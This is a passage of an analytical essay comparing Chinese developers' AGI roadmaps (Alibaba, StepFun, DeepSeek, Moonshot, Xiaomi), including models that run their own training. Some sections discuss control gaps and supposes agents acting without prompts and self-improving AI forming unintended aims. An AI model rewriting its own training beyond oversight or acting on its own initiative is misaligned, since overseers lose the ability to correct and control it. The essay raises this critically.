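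The records would also leave out people who looked at the car and bought another, and they can't show how drivers would use a feature that no car has yet. To learn that, someone has to build the feature and test it, or predict the result well enough to skip the test. Wu partly allows for this by saying that AI must continuously interact with the real world as well as collect data from it. But a carmaker may wait years to find out whether a design was right, so this interaction would give a model very few results to learn from.

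Wu compared the change he wants to one in self-driving cars, where engineers moved from writing rules to training systems directly on sensor data. This is a good example of raw data replacing human summaries, but weaker evidence that raw data lets AI surpass people, since many of these systems learn by copying recordings of human drivers.

Wu presented the stages as periods that AI as a whole passes through, but his explanation also implies that different fields could reach self-iteration at different times. If models already have access to all the relevant knowledge in mathematics, they could surpass people there without any data from the physical world, while still only assisting them in car design. Whether AGI itself requires physical data is a wider dispute.

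The other requirement is self-learning. Wu expects models to do the work of Alibaba's engineers by building their own training infrastructure, improving the flow of data into training and upgrading their own architecture. Separately, he expects models to keep learning after release, with every interaction adjusting their parameters. In his view, countless cycles of action and feedback will produce an early form of ASI, after which technology will advance faster than people can imagine.

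### Where AGI falls, and the Wuzhen speech

None of the three stages is AGI. Wu thought the industry had reached the stage of autonomous action, and in describing that stage he called better coding a necessary step on the path to AGI. AGI must therefore still have been ahead in September 2025, either later in that stage or around the start of self-iteration.

Wu was more explicit at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. In the transcript that zhangxinyue published, the second stage is "the transition toward" AGI and the third is the realisation of ASI. The article above the transcript calls the second stage AGI and reports Wu as saying that AGI is "no longer just a concept but a present reality", but the transcript contains no such statement. Wu said that the industry was at the very beginning of the transition, so by his account AGI had not arrived.

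The Wuzhen speech is better read as a new set of labels than as a new roadmap. Wu kept the same three relations between AI and people, and still tied the last stage to raw data and self-learning. He summarized the path as running from intelligent emergence to AGI and then to ASI, but those could just as easily be the points where each stage ends. Small differences in wording could also come from translation or editing, since the transcript is in English and was edited for clarity and brevity.

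Wu did make ASI sound more distant in Wuzhen, where he said that surpassing people "remains far in the future". In his September keynote, he had said that the path to ASI was becoming clearer "before our eyes". Both statements can be true, but someone who heard only the keynote might have expected ASI much sooner than someone who heard only the Wuzhen speech.

People's role changes between the stages. They supply the knowledge while AI learns from them, and they set the goals while it assists them. Wu didn't say what they would contribute once it surpasses them. He pictures life with ASI as having agents and robots working day and night in every household, factory and company, with perhaps the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, working for each person. That is still assistance, much as he describes it in the second stage. Presumably a system that surpasses people would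 continue to assist them, in which case his labels for the stages are not mutually exclusive.

### The 2026 keynote

When Wu spoke at Apsara again on 22 September 2026, he talked mostly about how much machines think. In the company's press release on LiveNews.co.nz, he put the amount at less than 3% of all human thinking and considered what would follow if it grew to 1,000 times human capacity, an increase of about 33,000-fold (1,000 ÷ 0.03). Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) gives the 3% as machines' share of total thinking, but he can't have meant that, because a share can't exceed 100%.

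Wu also predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work, according to Yicai Global. This is equivalent to the same forecast, since if machines do 1,000 units of thinking for every unit that people do, their share is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%. Wu said that machines already do 99.9% of physical work, so he may have applied that figure to thinking.

Alibaba has not published a method for counting thinking, and in *阿里的蒸汽机时代*, Huahua (画画, 2026) notes this and treats the number as a strategic assumption about market size. Huahua compares it to horsepower, the unit James Watt used to explain steam engines to customers who knew what a horse could do. The comparison is apt, but nobody outside Alibaba can yet check an amount of machine thinking the way a mine owner could check an engine's horsepower.

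A company could supply 1,000 times as much thought as humanity without surpassing people in the sense of the 2025 keynote, by running enough copies of an agent no cleverer than an average office worker. Those agents might still be extremely useful. Wu imagined over a million agents studying a rare disease for years, or a Mars spacecraft project divided into more than ten million subtasks. NetEase's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) gives the example of progeria, which makes children age prematurely. Only a few hundred patients are on record worldwide, too few for a drug company to recover its costs. Cheap machine thinking would help with the shortage of researchers, but less with the shortage of raw data that comes from having so few patients to study.

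Wu still described ASI as the goal and recursive self-improvement as the way to reach it. In Li Xinma's account, a model would repeatedly find its weaknesses from real feedback, design experiments, build training data and evaluate the results. Alibaba also said its planned Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, were meant to handle longer and more complex tasks and move towards ASI.

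Neither Li Xinma nor Yicai Global reports that Wu repeated the three stages, or mentions raw data from the physical world as a condition for ASI. The closest is a remark in Li Xinma's article that a clever brain is not enough, and that AI must also understand sounds, images, facial expressions and movements as people do. In a year, the self-learning half of self-iteration had become more concrete, while the raw-data half had received much less attention.

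### Whether agents supply what self-iteration needs

Wu's step from autonomous action to self-iteration depends on agents bringing in data and feedback as they spread, and they are spreading. Zhao Ying (赵颖, 2026), in *阿里云WAIC论坛*, reported on an Alibaba Cloud forum in July 2026 whose message was that agents were becoming the "first user" of cloud computing. An official from China's State Information Center told the forum that the country's daily token use had passed 140 trillion. At the insurer Ping An, according to Huahua, daily use rose from about 30 billion tokens to more than 300 billion in less than a year.

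But a token count measures how much text models process, and a model may learn nothing from that text. Limited access also restricts what models can learn. Huahua observed that many companies use AI for everyday office work but rarely give it access to contract approvals, customer accounts, product releases or financial systems. Work in these areas requires authorisation, testing and a person who takes responsibility. It is also where an agent would learn the most about how a business works.

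Even complete access to an office would supply mostly the wrong kind of data. An agent in a carmaker's purchasing department reads emails, orders and reports, all written by people. This is second-hand knowledge by Wu's own standard, and the agent could process a million orders without receiving one reading from a vehicle. *Alibaba Cloud founder* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company's founder was still arguing that the next generation of foundation models needs scientific data. There would be less reason to argue this if ordinary use of agents already produced enough of it.

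The data would then have to reach Alibaba. Many business customers want to prevent that, and Shan Zhu (山竹, 2026), in *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻*, lists data isolation among the problems companies have to solve before they can use agents widely. Alibaba's open models also make collection harder, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need to send Alibaba any data. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by September 2026, and Li Xinma puts their downloads at over 3 billion.

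Wu said in 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era, with its models running on every kind of device, remembering their users and updating their own parameters. Each copy might then learn from its own user. He didn't explain how the lessons from millions of copies, many of them private, would be combined into one model that surpasses people.

His argument about feedback is better supported. Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads the Qwen language-model project, described how Qwen3.8-Max ran the month of training experiments that Alibaba announced in September 2026. According to Shan Zhu's report, the model searched internal test logs and user comments for its weaknesses. It set up a process to generate training data for those weaknesses, designed experiments and diagnosed errors. It tried the data on small models, and only data that worked there was used to train Qwen3.8-Max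 itself.

Using the model did help to improve it, much as Wu had predicted. It is unclear how much, because Alibaba combined the method with other post-training, and the five-point rise in the model's score came from both. The feedback was about the model's own mistakes, and the model produced the training data itself, so neither was raw data about the physical world of the kind a carmaker's engineers would recognise.

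Two other experiments were similar. In one, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a chip it had never encountered, and nearly doubled the amount of work each running copy could do. In the other, it started from the specification of a bus module, a part that carries data around a chip. Over more than 60 hours, it called chip-design tools more than 10,000 times and reduced the module's area by 42% with no loss of performance. The model could quickly learn which changes worked because software can measure speed and area many times a day, which isn't possible for the success of next year's car.

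On this evidence, Wu was partly right about the step. Agents can supply plenty of feedback on digital work, and Alibaba has started to use it. But they don't automatically supply raw physical data, which requires sensors, laboratory equipment and the consent of whoever owns the records. Whether a carmaker shares its vehicles' data, for example, need not depend on whether it uses agents.

### Tests, dates and control

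Wu gave no test for entering any of the stages. This mattered little when he placed the industry in the second stage, because models were clearly using tools. Qwen3.8-Max has since run part of its own training, which fits part of his description of self-learning, but without a test it is unclear whether that is enough to count as self-iteration.

He didn't date the stages either. In Wuzhen he was confident that China could meet a State Council target for 2035, but that target concerns the use of AI across the economy and society. His own dates were mostly for equipment. In 2025 he expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy by 2032 as in 2022, and in 2026 he set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for 2032. Meeting that target would show that Alibaba had built the data centres, but not whether ASI was close.

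The roadmap's most serious omission is how people would control the AI. Wu said people would define the goals in the autonomous action stage, but he didn't say who would define them in the self-iteration stage. Control would be most needed there, because an AI that rewrites its own training could end up with aims its developers didn't intend. Wu did raise the question of how people would coexist with ASI, but he answered that Alibaba was optimistic and went on to talk about productivity.

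Li Xinma reports that Wu said at the 2026 conference that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values, though he was explaining why models need to perceive and interact. Alibaba Cloud's new services for agents include identity checks, permissions and records of what an agent has done. These can stop an agent from opening a file or making a payment without approval, but they can't show what a model has learned from training data it wrote for itself. Liu's account of the training loop includes a test of whether new data improves the model, but no separate test of whether the data makes the model behave in unwanted ways.

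## StepFun's path through world modelling

Alibaba's roadmap leaves data from the physical world to its last stage, while StepFun's path starts with a simulation of the world. Jiang Daxin, StepFun's founder, has described the path both as three phases in how AI deals with the world and as an order for building models that ends with a world model. He gave neither version numbered levels or dates.

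### Three phases

Jiang set out the phases in September 2024, during a discussion between AI founders at Alibaba's Apsara Conference. Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* translates them as "simulating the world, exploring the world, and summarizing the world". Jiang illustrated each phase with a recent system from another company.

For simulation, Jiang chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI had previously used separate models for understanding images, generating them and processing speech. Jiang thought combining these abilities would help AI simulate the physical world, which also mixes sights, sounds and language. For exploration, he chose version 12 of Tesla's self-driving software, which controls the car directly from sensor data.

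For the last phase he chose o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. He said GPT-4 could divide a problem into steps but followed a single path through them, while o1 could try several paths, notice mistakes and go back. He considered this kind of slow reasoning necessary for summarizing and understanding the world. By "summarizing" he seems to have meant drawing general rules from particular cases.

The phases are easier to tell apart by how a system learns. It first imitates recorded data, then acts and receives feedback, and finally finds regularities that people have not stated. Jiang didn't define the phases this way at the conference, and two of his examples fit these definitions badly. Tesla's software learned largely by imitating human drivers, even though it acts on real streets. o1 gained much of its ability through reinforcement learning, which is closer to exploration. Jiang's examples show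 what he wanted AI to do in each phase better than they show how it should learn.

### A robot and a bag of rice

Suppose a household robot has to put a half-empty bag of rice on a shelf, and has never handled a soft bag before.

In the simulating phase, the robot has learned from videos of people lifting boxes, bottles and bags. It predicts that a bag of rice will fold where a hand grips it and that the rice will run to the bottom. But a video doesn't record how hard a hand squeezes, so the robot can't tell whether the bag will slip.

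In the exploring phase, the robot pinches one corner and lifts the bag two centimetres. The bag slides, so the robot tries again with one hand underneath, and this time the bag stays put. The robot has now learned something about this bag that none of the videos showed. Its earlier learning still helps it rule out the worst grips without trying them and spilling the rice.

By the summarizing phase, the robot has also handled a pouch of water and a sack of dog food. It works out that the contents of all three keep moving after the hand stops, so it should let them settle before adjusting its grip. It then picks up a bag of flour correctly on the first attempt.

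The phases need not come strictly in this order. A robot can explore with a poor simulation, and a rule it discovers later will improve the simulation. Jiang said that all three phases had seen breakthroughs within a few months. *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (zhangxinyue, 2025), which uses another English name for the company, lists three technical directions he named for StepFun in May 2025. They were reinforcement learning for better reasoning (matching the third phase), a single model that both understands and generates images (the first), and agents that work in the physical world through cars and humanoid robots (the second). StepFun was therefore working on all three phases at once, so "phase" is a slightly misleading word.

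### From separate models to a world model

The second sequence is about what to build. A modality is a type of data, such as text, images or sound. Jingxiang Studio (镜相工作室, 2026), in *阶跃星辰：一家AI公司找答案的三年*, a critical profile of StepFun, gives Jiang's plan as follows:

1. Models that each handle a single modality.
2. Multimodal models, which handle several.
3. Models that unify multimodal understanding and generation.
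4. A world model.

The profile describes this route as unchanged since StepFun's founding in 2023. It made that judgement three years later, but Jiang's May 2025 interview with zhangxinyue supports the later steps. He said that combining understanding and generation was crucial to building a world model and advancing towards AGI. He expected models that integrate visual, spatial and other forms of intelligence to lead to AGI eventually.

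Simulating the world is the first of StepFun's phases, but building a world model is the last step in its modality sequence. That sequence is probably mainly a plan for achieving the first phase. If so, StepFun could complete all four steps and still have most of the work of exploring and summarizing left to do.

Understanding means working out what data represents, for example to answer a question about a photograph. Generation means producing new data, such as a picture from a written description. Developers have often used separate models for the two. A unified model does both with largely the same parameters, so what it learns from looking at pictures of bags can also help it draw one.

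A world model needs something like both abilities. In simplified notation, it estimates

p(next observation | past observations, actions),

which is the probability of each possible next observation, given what the system has already observed and what it does. To use the information on the right of the bar, the model has to understand the scene. To produce what is on the left, it has to generate a prediction. A robot about to lift the rice, for example, needs to recognise how the bag is lying and predict how it will look after the lift.

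Two separate models could lose information between them. If the first can pass on only a caption, such as "a half-empty bag of rice on a table", the second may draw the rice in the wrong end of the bag. In his own, more general explanation, Jiang told zhangxinyue that using one model for images would make the generated content meaningful and suited to its context.

This is a good argument for sharing information, but it doesn't prove that one model must do everything. Two models can exchange detailed internal data as well as captions. A robot's world model may not need to generate pictures if predicting the bag's position and weight is enough to choose a grip. Whether AGI needs a world model is a separate dispute.

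StepFun's researchers have worked on image generation in *NextStep-1*, by Han, Li and colleagues, among them Jiang and the company's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu. NextStep-1 generates an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. It represents the pieces as continuous numerical values, whereas some other systems choose each piece from a fixed set of codes. Generating images the same way as text makes it easier to put both in one model.

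The project's slides for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, present image generation as the foundation for video, physical intelligence and world models. StepFun's researchers used their own NextStep-1 as the example of image generation, but illustrated the later stages with other companies' systems: ByteDance's video model Seedance, a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3.

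### Jiang's forecast for agents

At the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai on 12 September 2025, Jiang made three predictions about AI agents. According to TMTPOST's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025), he expected them to work effectively for longer, and so take on longer and more complex tasks without help. He also expected them to move from the digital world into the physical one, and to shift from learning by experience to "self-evolution", in which they learn from interaction with themselves and their surroundings.

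"Experience" here refers to the record of what people have done. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used the word in nearly the opposite sense at the same conference a day earlier. Li Wenyao (李文瑶, 2025) reported in *2025外滩大会* that Sutton called the coming period the "era of experience", in which AI would gain new knowledge by interacting directly with the world. Sutton's "experience" was much the same as what Jiang called self-evolution.

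Their reasons were also similar. Sutton said that the gains from human data were approaching their limit. Jiang said that human data is limited and biased, and that AI can't surpass human intelligence by relying on it alone, as GMT8 Press reported in *Intelligent entities will present three major development trends in the future* (2025). For example, videos of people show how to lift a bag with five fingers, but they may not show the best method for a robot with a two-fingered gripper.

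StepFun had already learned that more human data doesn't always help. In 2024 it ran Maopaoya (冒泡鸭), an app for chatting with fictional characters. Early employees told Jingxiang Studio that they had believed in a "data flywheel", in which users' conversations would improve the model and a better model would attract more users. The team found that the conversations did little for the model's general ability. StepFun closed the app in September 2025, the same month as Jiang's forecast. This only partly supports his point, because conversations for entertainment teach a model little about complex work. Records of skilled people doing that work might have been much more useful.

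Jiang's argument also leaves open whether interaction would supply enough of what human data lacks. An agent can learn quickly from a dropped bag, but one designing cars, as in Wu's example, would still wait years for results. He gave no figures for how long agents would work and no dates for the three changes, so the forecast gives a direction but outsiders can't easily check it.

### What StepFun has released

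StepFun has products for the first two steps of its modality sequence and part of the third.

| Step | Examples of StepFun's work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Single modality | Step-1, a language model (2024) | Released |
| Several modalities | Step-1V (2024), Step 3 (2025), Step 3.7 Flash (2026) | Released |
| Unified understanding and generation | Step-Audio for speech (2025); NextStep-1 towards the same goal for images | Released for speech; research for images |
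| World model | None among its main releases | No product |

Jingxiang Studio reports that StepFun presented models for the first two steps of its roadmap, Step-1 and Step-1V, at the same event in March 2024, eleven months after its founding. By May 2025 it had released 22 models, and the industry was calling it the "Multimodal King", according to zhangxinyue.

The third step has gone furthest in speech. In the slide deck *如何引入多模态大模型，丰富你的产品体验*, StepFun product manager Bai Huancheng (白宦成, 2025) describes Step-Audio as unifying generation and understanding. A system that first converts speech to text may lose the speaker's tone, whereas a unified model can detect that someone is upset and answer more gently.

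In spring 2026, StepFun was still selling separate models for understanding and editing images. *Step 3.7 Flash*, the documentation for the model of that name, describes a language model with 196 billion parameters joined to a vision encoder with 1.8 billion, which converts images into a form the language model can use. StepFun had released a much smaller model for editing images, StepImageEdit2, a month earlier. Zhidongxi reports that it can produce a picture in half a second to two seconds. Selling the models separately can make commercial sense, because a customer who wants to retouch a photograph doesn't need a model that can also read a contract, but Jiang's plan is for a unified model.

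Video should bring StepFun closer to a world model, because a video model has to predict how a scene changes over time. StepFun released Step-Video-T2V, which generates video from text, in February 2025. Duan Nan, who had led the company's work on video generation, left that June with some of the team's core members, according to Jingxiang Studio. Even a strong video model would fall short of a world model. It can show a hand lifting a bag in a plausible way, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it pulls a particular bag a little harder.

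StepFun has shown more results in reasoning, which Jiang connected with the summarizing phase. At an event in February 2025, he demonstrated an agent that read the news, identified the stocks it might affect and wrote a report, according to Huanqiu. In January 2026, StepFun released Step-Audio-R1.1, a speech model that came first in a ranking of spoken reasoning with 96.4% accuracy, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. Because tests like this use questions whose answers people already know, they show that a model can reason, which Jiang considered necessary for summarizing the world, but not that it can find a rule nobody has stated.

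StepFun's agents have mostly explored phone screens. DoNews lists two releases from December 2025: GELab-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter agent that can run on the phone itself, and Step-GUI, which covers more than 200 app scenarios. An agent that taps the wrong button can see the result and try again, but this feedback includes very little about weight, friction or how rice moves in a bag.

Jiang was also interested in devices because, he told zhangxinyue, phones and AI glasses could collect data about a user's surroundings, which an agent needs to understand what the user wants. By early 2026, more than 42 million phones from OPPO, Honor, ZTE and other makers carried StepFun's models. But Jingxiang Studio points out that StepFun had to agree with those makers on what a model could do and which apps it could use. In October 2026, StepFun launched its own agent phone for 3,999 yuan, with its own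 operating system. StepFun now has more control over what its agent can perceive and do, but it also has to pay for developing, selling and repairing the phone.

StepFun's newest flagship, Step 5, is further from the physical world. The company released it on 1 December 2026 for coding, software engineering and professional work. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported in *反思“窄而深”* that the model has about 600 billion parameters and uses 53% fewer output tokens per task than its preview version. StepFun gave it a "narrow and deep" design, with many successive layers, hoping it would do more of its reasoning inside the network and write less of it out.

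Zhang Xiangyu told students and teachers at Tsinghua University that much of the saving came from good post-training data, and that there was no clear evidence the depth had caused it. Depth alone had not solved reasoning over many steps either. For the next model, he said he might consider running the same layers repeatedly and correcting the model at intermediate points during training.

He also doubted that code would be enough for understanding the world. Code is one way to represent the physical world, he said, but the human brain clearly doesn't work that way, and he believed there must be a more fundamental representation that is easier to learn. A program can describe a bag of rice as a shape with a weight and a position, but someone has to decide in advance which properties to include. A world model trained on sights, sounds and touch might learn on its own that the movement of the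 rice matters.

On 7 December 2026, StepFun advertised on its website for specialists to help develop an "embodied brain" to plan and reason for general-purpose robots, and a detailed simulated environment for testing them. The tasks include housework, factory assembly and using two arms together, and the system is meant to recover when an attempt fails. National Business Daily asked whether StepFun was entering the robot business but had received no answer by publication. The newspaper interpreted the recruitment as technical exploration, which seems right because StepFun has no robot product of its own.

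The simulated environment could let StepFun begin exploring before it finishes its world model. Physics simulators usually calculate movement from human-written equations, so a robot can practise lifting a virtual bag thousands of times without a learned model of the world. But the practice is less useful when the equations are less accurate, and loose rice in a soft bag is much harder to simulate accurately than a solid box.

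## Chinese developers that pursue AGI without numbered levels

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi also want to build AGI, but their leaders mostly talk about the next research problem. Unlike Zhipu, Alibaba and StepFun, they don't give levels, but DeepSeek's founder did describe an ordered path to AGI at a closed investor meeting in May 2026. A record of the meeting leaked that July.

### DeepSeek's three bets and its staircase

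Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer of open-weight models, and has backed it with money from his hedge fund. In a 2024 interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that even people inside the company did not agree on a roadmap to AGI. DeepSeek was instead betting on three routes in parallel: mathematics and code, multimodality, and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to Go because a computer can check the results, so a model might become very capable by teaching itself.

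By 2026 Liang did put the stages of AI development in order. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 李蕾、温梦华, 2026) reports that he compared them to a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the step for 2026 was agents. Continual learning would come next, followed by a "singularity", when a model can do everything people can do and develops its own next version. The last step would be embodied intelligence, with robots that do housework and look after the elderly. Since robots come after the singularity, "everything people can do" must mean mental work.

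An institution that invested in DeepSeek told Li Lei and Wen that the record was genuine, but DeepSeek had still not officially confirmed it when EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) appeared in October. Huxiu (虎嗅, 2026), which published the full text as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）*, warned that it was produced by speech recognition and then tidied up by an AI. The text doesn't separate the speakers, and names and numbers may be wrong. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, which suggests the record is genuine. The order of the steps is therefore probably reliable, though the exact wording may not be, and DeepSeek has not published them as a roadmap.

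### Why continual learning comes next

Liang thinks agents are limited mainly because they can't learn from a correction and retain it, as a new employee can. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. If a manager tells an agent that prepares expense reports to file train tickets under a different heading, the agent can follow the correction while it is in the text the model is reading. Once that text is gone, the agent makes the old mistake again unless someone has saved the correction and supplies it each time.

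In The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang describes learning as a problem that many techniques might help to solve. He says that nobody in the world has found a method that really works, and that DeepSeek has many promising ideas but has not made any of them work. The research needs few chips and no full-time team, so he compares it to a lucky dip that anyone at the company can try.

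He puts continual learning before general intelligence because building a general system by hand takes a huge amount of labour. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. In his view, a model that kept learning would speed up the company's own research, after which general intelligence would be easy. The claim about faster research is convincing, but the claim that general intelligence would then be easy is much less certain, because a model could get steadily better at the work people give it and still be poor at work that provides little feedback.

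One investor asked whether AGI would arrive gradually, with no critical point. Liang agreed that there was none but said progress would be non-linear, because AI can speed up AI research. Progress without a critical point can still lead to the singularity he describes. Suppose the first version of a model takes 12 months to build, and each version lets the team build the next in 80% of the time. The versions then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. However many there are, the total stays below 60 months (12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60). No single version is a turning point, but the time between versions shrinks towards zero as month 60 approaches.

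In practice, a shortage of chips would probably slow this down at DeepSeek. Liang said that the largest models abroad use about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as the largest Chinese ones. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it was raising. Better ideas can reduce the computing power a model needs, but training it still takes time.

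Liang also measures progress by how useful DeepSeek's models are to DeepSeek itself. He said this was their first goal, because a model that helps its developers brings the next version sooner. Phoenix Technology's (凤凰网科技) *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones within the year, but "that is not yet AGI".

The biggest change since 2024 is in DeepSeek's approach to multimodality, which was then one of the three bets. Liang now says that DeepSeek works only on the main line of AGI, which excludes 3D and video generation. Huxiu's summary describes multimodality and world models as components that DeepSeek will build when it needs them. ChinaTalk reports a stronger claim from Liang, that world models are irrelevant to higher intelligence, but in both accounts DeepSeek is not making the same bet as StepFun.

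ChinaTalk also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the meeting. This is a serious gap in the plan, because its fourth step is a model that builds its own successor.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI develops the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, the summit where Tang Jie described his five layers of thinking. Yang's talk was mostly about engineering. According to ChinaTalk's summary, he wanted to improve token efficiency and long context, and expected stronger agents to result.

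Yang said that Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, had doubled token efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each piece of text. For a developer running out of good text, this is about as useful as finding twice as much. Muon could make training unstable, so his team added a correction called QK-Clip and then trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 without trouble.

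Context is the text a model can take into account at once. Yang said K2 could handle two to three hundred tool calls, and an agent has to keep track of what it asked for and what came back in each one. A standard model uses full attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only about tenfold, but the summary may lose something important. Yang said that Moonshot's version, Kimi Linear, ran six to ten times faster than full attention and did better on long-horizon tasks.

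Yang's other theme was "taste". According to Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), he argued that scaling takes more than computing power. Electricity is the same whichever power station it comes from, but in his view tokens from different models are not interchangeable. He said that building a model is "essentially creating a worldview", and that an agent shaped by a chief executive would behave quite differently from one shaped by a musician, according to Caixin Global. He expected models to develop separate personalities.

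If he is right, a single scale of capability levels leaves out taste, which also matters. Two models could both finish a month-long design project without help, and so reach the same level, even if a client would accept only one of the designs. But taste doesn't replace capability, because a model with excellent taste is still no use to the client if it loses track of the project after two days.

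In a talk on 16 June 2026, Yang also predicted that AI would lead research in 2027 and that AI programming would see a fundamental breakthrough within two or three years, Zhidongxi reported. These predictions are easier to prove wrong than Alibaba's three stages, which have no dates, but the first still needs a definition of "lead". An AI that runs every experiment in a laboratory isn't leading the research if a person chooses which questions to study.

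### Autonomous learning at AGI-Next

A panel at the same summit discussed what would follow reinforcement learning, and the moderator suggested autonomous learning, or self-learning. The panellists included Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI and now Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. Both gave personal opinions, and Lin said that in theory he could not comment on company strategy, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

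Yao thought people used "autonomous learning" to mean several different things, such as a chatbot adapting to one user, a coding model getting used to a company's documents, or a system exploring a science as a doctoral student does. Each needs its own tasks and its own way of rewarding success, so he thought the difficulty was more about data and tasks than about finding one method.

He also said that it had already begun, citing Cursor, a coding product whose developers retrained its models every few hours on fresh user data, and Claude, Anthropic's model, which had written 95% of the code of its own project. Cursor is the better example because its models learn from the new data, whereas writing the software around a model can make the whole system more useful without the model learning anything. Yao partly allows for this, because he counts the software as half of an AI system.

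He expected gradual change and thought the main obstacle was imagination. Better reasoning had been fairly easy to picture, for example as a score on mathematics problems rising from 10 to 80. He asked what would persuade anyone if a company announced in 2027 that its model had achieved self-learning. The evidence might be a trading system that makes a lot of money, or a solution to a scientific problem that had defeated people. Neither would be conclusive, since a trading system can make money by luck and a model can solve a hard problem without having learned anything since its training.

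Lin agreed that self-learning would be at the centre of the next paradigm, although he thought reinforcement learning was still at an early stage. He said that talking with people doesn't necessarily make a model smarter, and that a longer context often makes it dumber. Four months earlier, his chief executive, Eddie Wu, had been far more hopeful about models that learn from every interaction. Lin's remark suggests that a large supply of conversations is not enough, which StepFun also found with its app for fictional characters. It doesn't refute Wu, because a model that only rereads old conversations is different from one that changes its parameters.

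Lin wanted models with more initiative. Today a person has to prompt a model, but in future the environment might do so, and the model would decide for itself what to do. An agent watching a warehouse, for instance, could notice that a delivery is late and order from another supplier before anyone asks. Lin said that this would create a greater risk than offensive or false text, because the model could do the wrong thing. He called this problem behavioural safety, and compared the developer's job to raising a child, who needs values as well as abilities.

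Lin thought that an automated AI researcher might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standard process. Liang's staircase instead puts continual learning before a model that builds its successor. Alibaba's later experiment with Qwen3.8-Max partly supports Lin's view, since the procedure was largely repeatable, but finding a new kind of architecture would be a harder test.

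The speakers disagreed about pace as well. Tang was very confident that 2026 would bring a paradigm change. Lin said that progress feels linear to developers and only looks sudden to everyone else, and he thought that memory good enough to feel like an old friend's was at least a year away. Yao still considered OpenAI the company most likely to lead the next paradigm. He said that Chinese teams are quick once someone has proved that a method works, but few want to explore continual learning because nobody knows whether it can be done. DeepSeek's lucky dip is a direct attempt to overcome this reluctance, since an employee who tries an idea and fails loses very little.

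When he spoke about Tencent itself, Yao described a direction for products more than a path to AGI. For consumers, he wanted to give models more context. A better answer to "What should I eat today?" may depend more on knowing that it is cold outside and what the user's spouse likes than on having a stronger model. For business tools, Tencent could learn from the real work of its own engineers, while a start-up would have to buy such data.

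### Xiaomi and the claim that AGI has arrived

Xiaomi makes phones and cars and has released a model with more than a trillion parameters, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026). Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved and that self-evolution, in which AI improves itself, would come next.

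Her remarks at a Beijing conference that June suggest what she expects of AGI. National Business Daily's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) reported her saying that the previous generation of models was strongest at execution and did nearly perfect work when the instructions were clear. The best models, she said, were now moving into more abstract work, such as planning experiments and designing measures of their success. They still lagged behind top researchers mainly in the ability to ask valuable questions, and stronger models in better agent systems were closing that gap.

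On this view, AGI is a system that can do most mental work once someone has set the problem; it doesn't have to choose the problem itself. This definition is reasonable, since many capable people spend their careers on problems that others set. But it is much less demanding than Zhipu's standard of original knowledge on a par with relativity, where asking the right question was a large part of the achievement. Liang would presumably reject the definition too, because he doesn't think agents that can't keep learning have reached general intelligence.

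"Nearly perfect" is also generous for professional work. Two months later, Zhipu still placed law at an early stage of its Co-work level. Clear instructions may explain part of the difference, because a lawyer who could specify every point a contract must cover would already have done much of the job.

An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore who also spoke on the June panel, believed in self-evolution as a direction but doubted that AI could manage it alone. He said that weaker AI can't keep the process going in a closed environment because it depends on feedback from real users. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua University, also chief scientist of the developer ModelBest, compared AI that makes AI to machines that make machines. He thought that people should still provide the outermost driving force, which fits Luo's view that asking the questions is the part models do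 worst.

### Whether a developer should publish levels

The best reason to publish levels is that they make a company define success in advance. A developer that waits until it has a product can pick a definition that the product already meets, as Yao's question about self-learning illustrates. Yan Junjie of MiniMax has pledged to take no salary until AGI arrives, which requires some way to decide when it has.

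Levels could also help with safety. If a company expects models to act without a prompt, it can decide beforehand which tools they may use and who can stop them. Lin described the danger on a panel, but that remark doesn't oblige Alibaba to act. A published level with a safety condition would give outsiders a commitment to hold the company to. None of the Chinese roadmaps attaches safety conditions to its levels yet.

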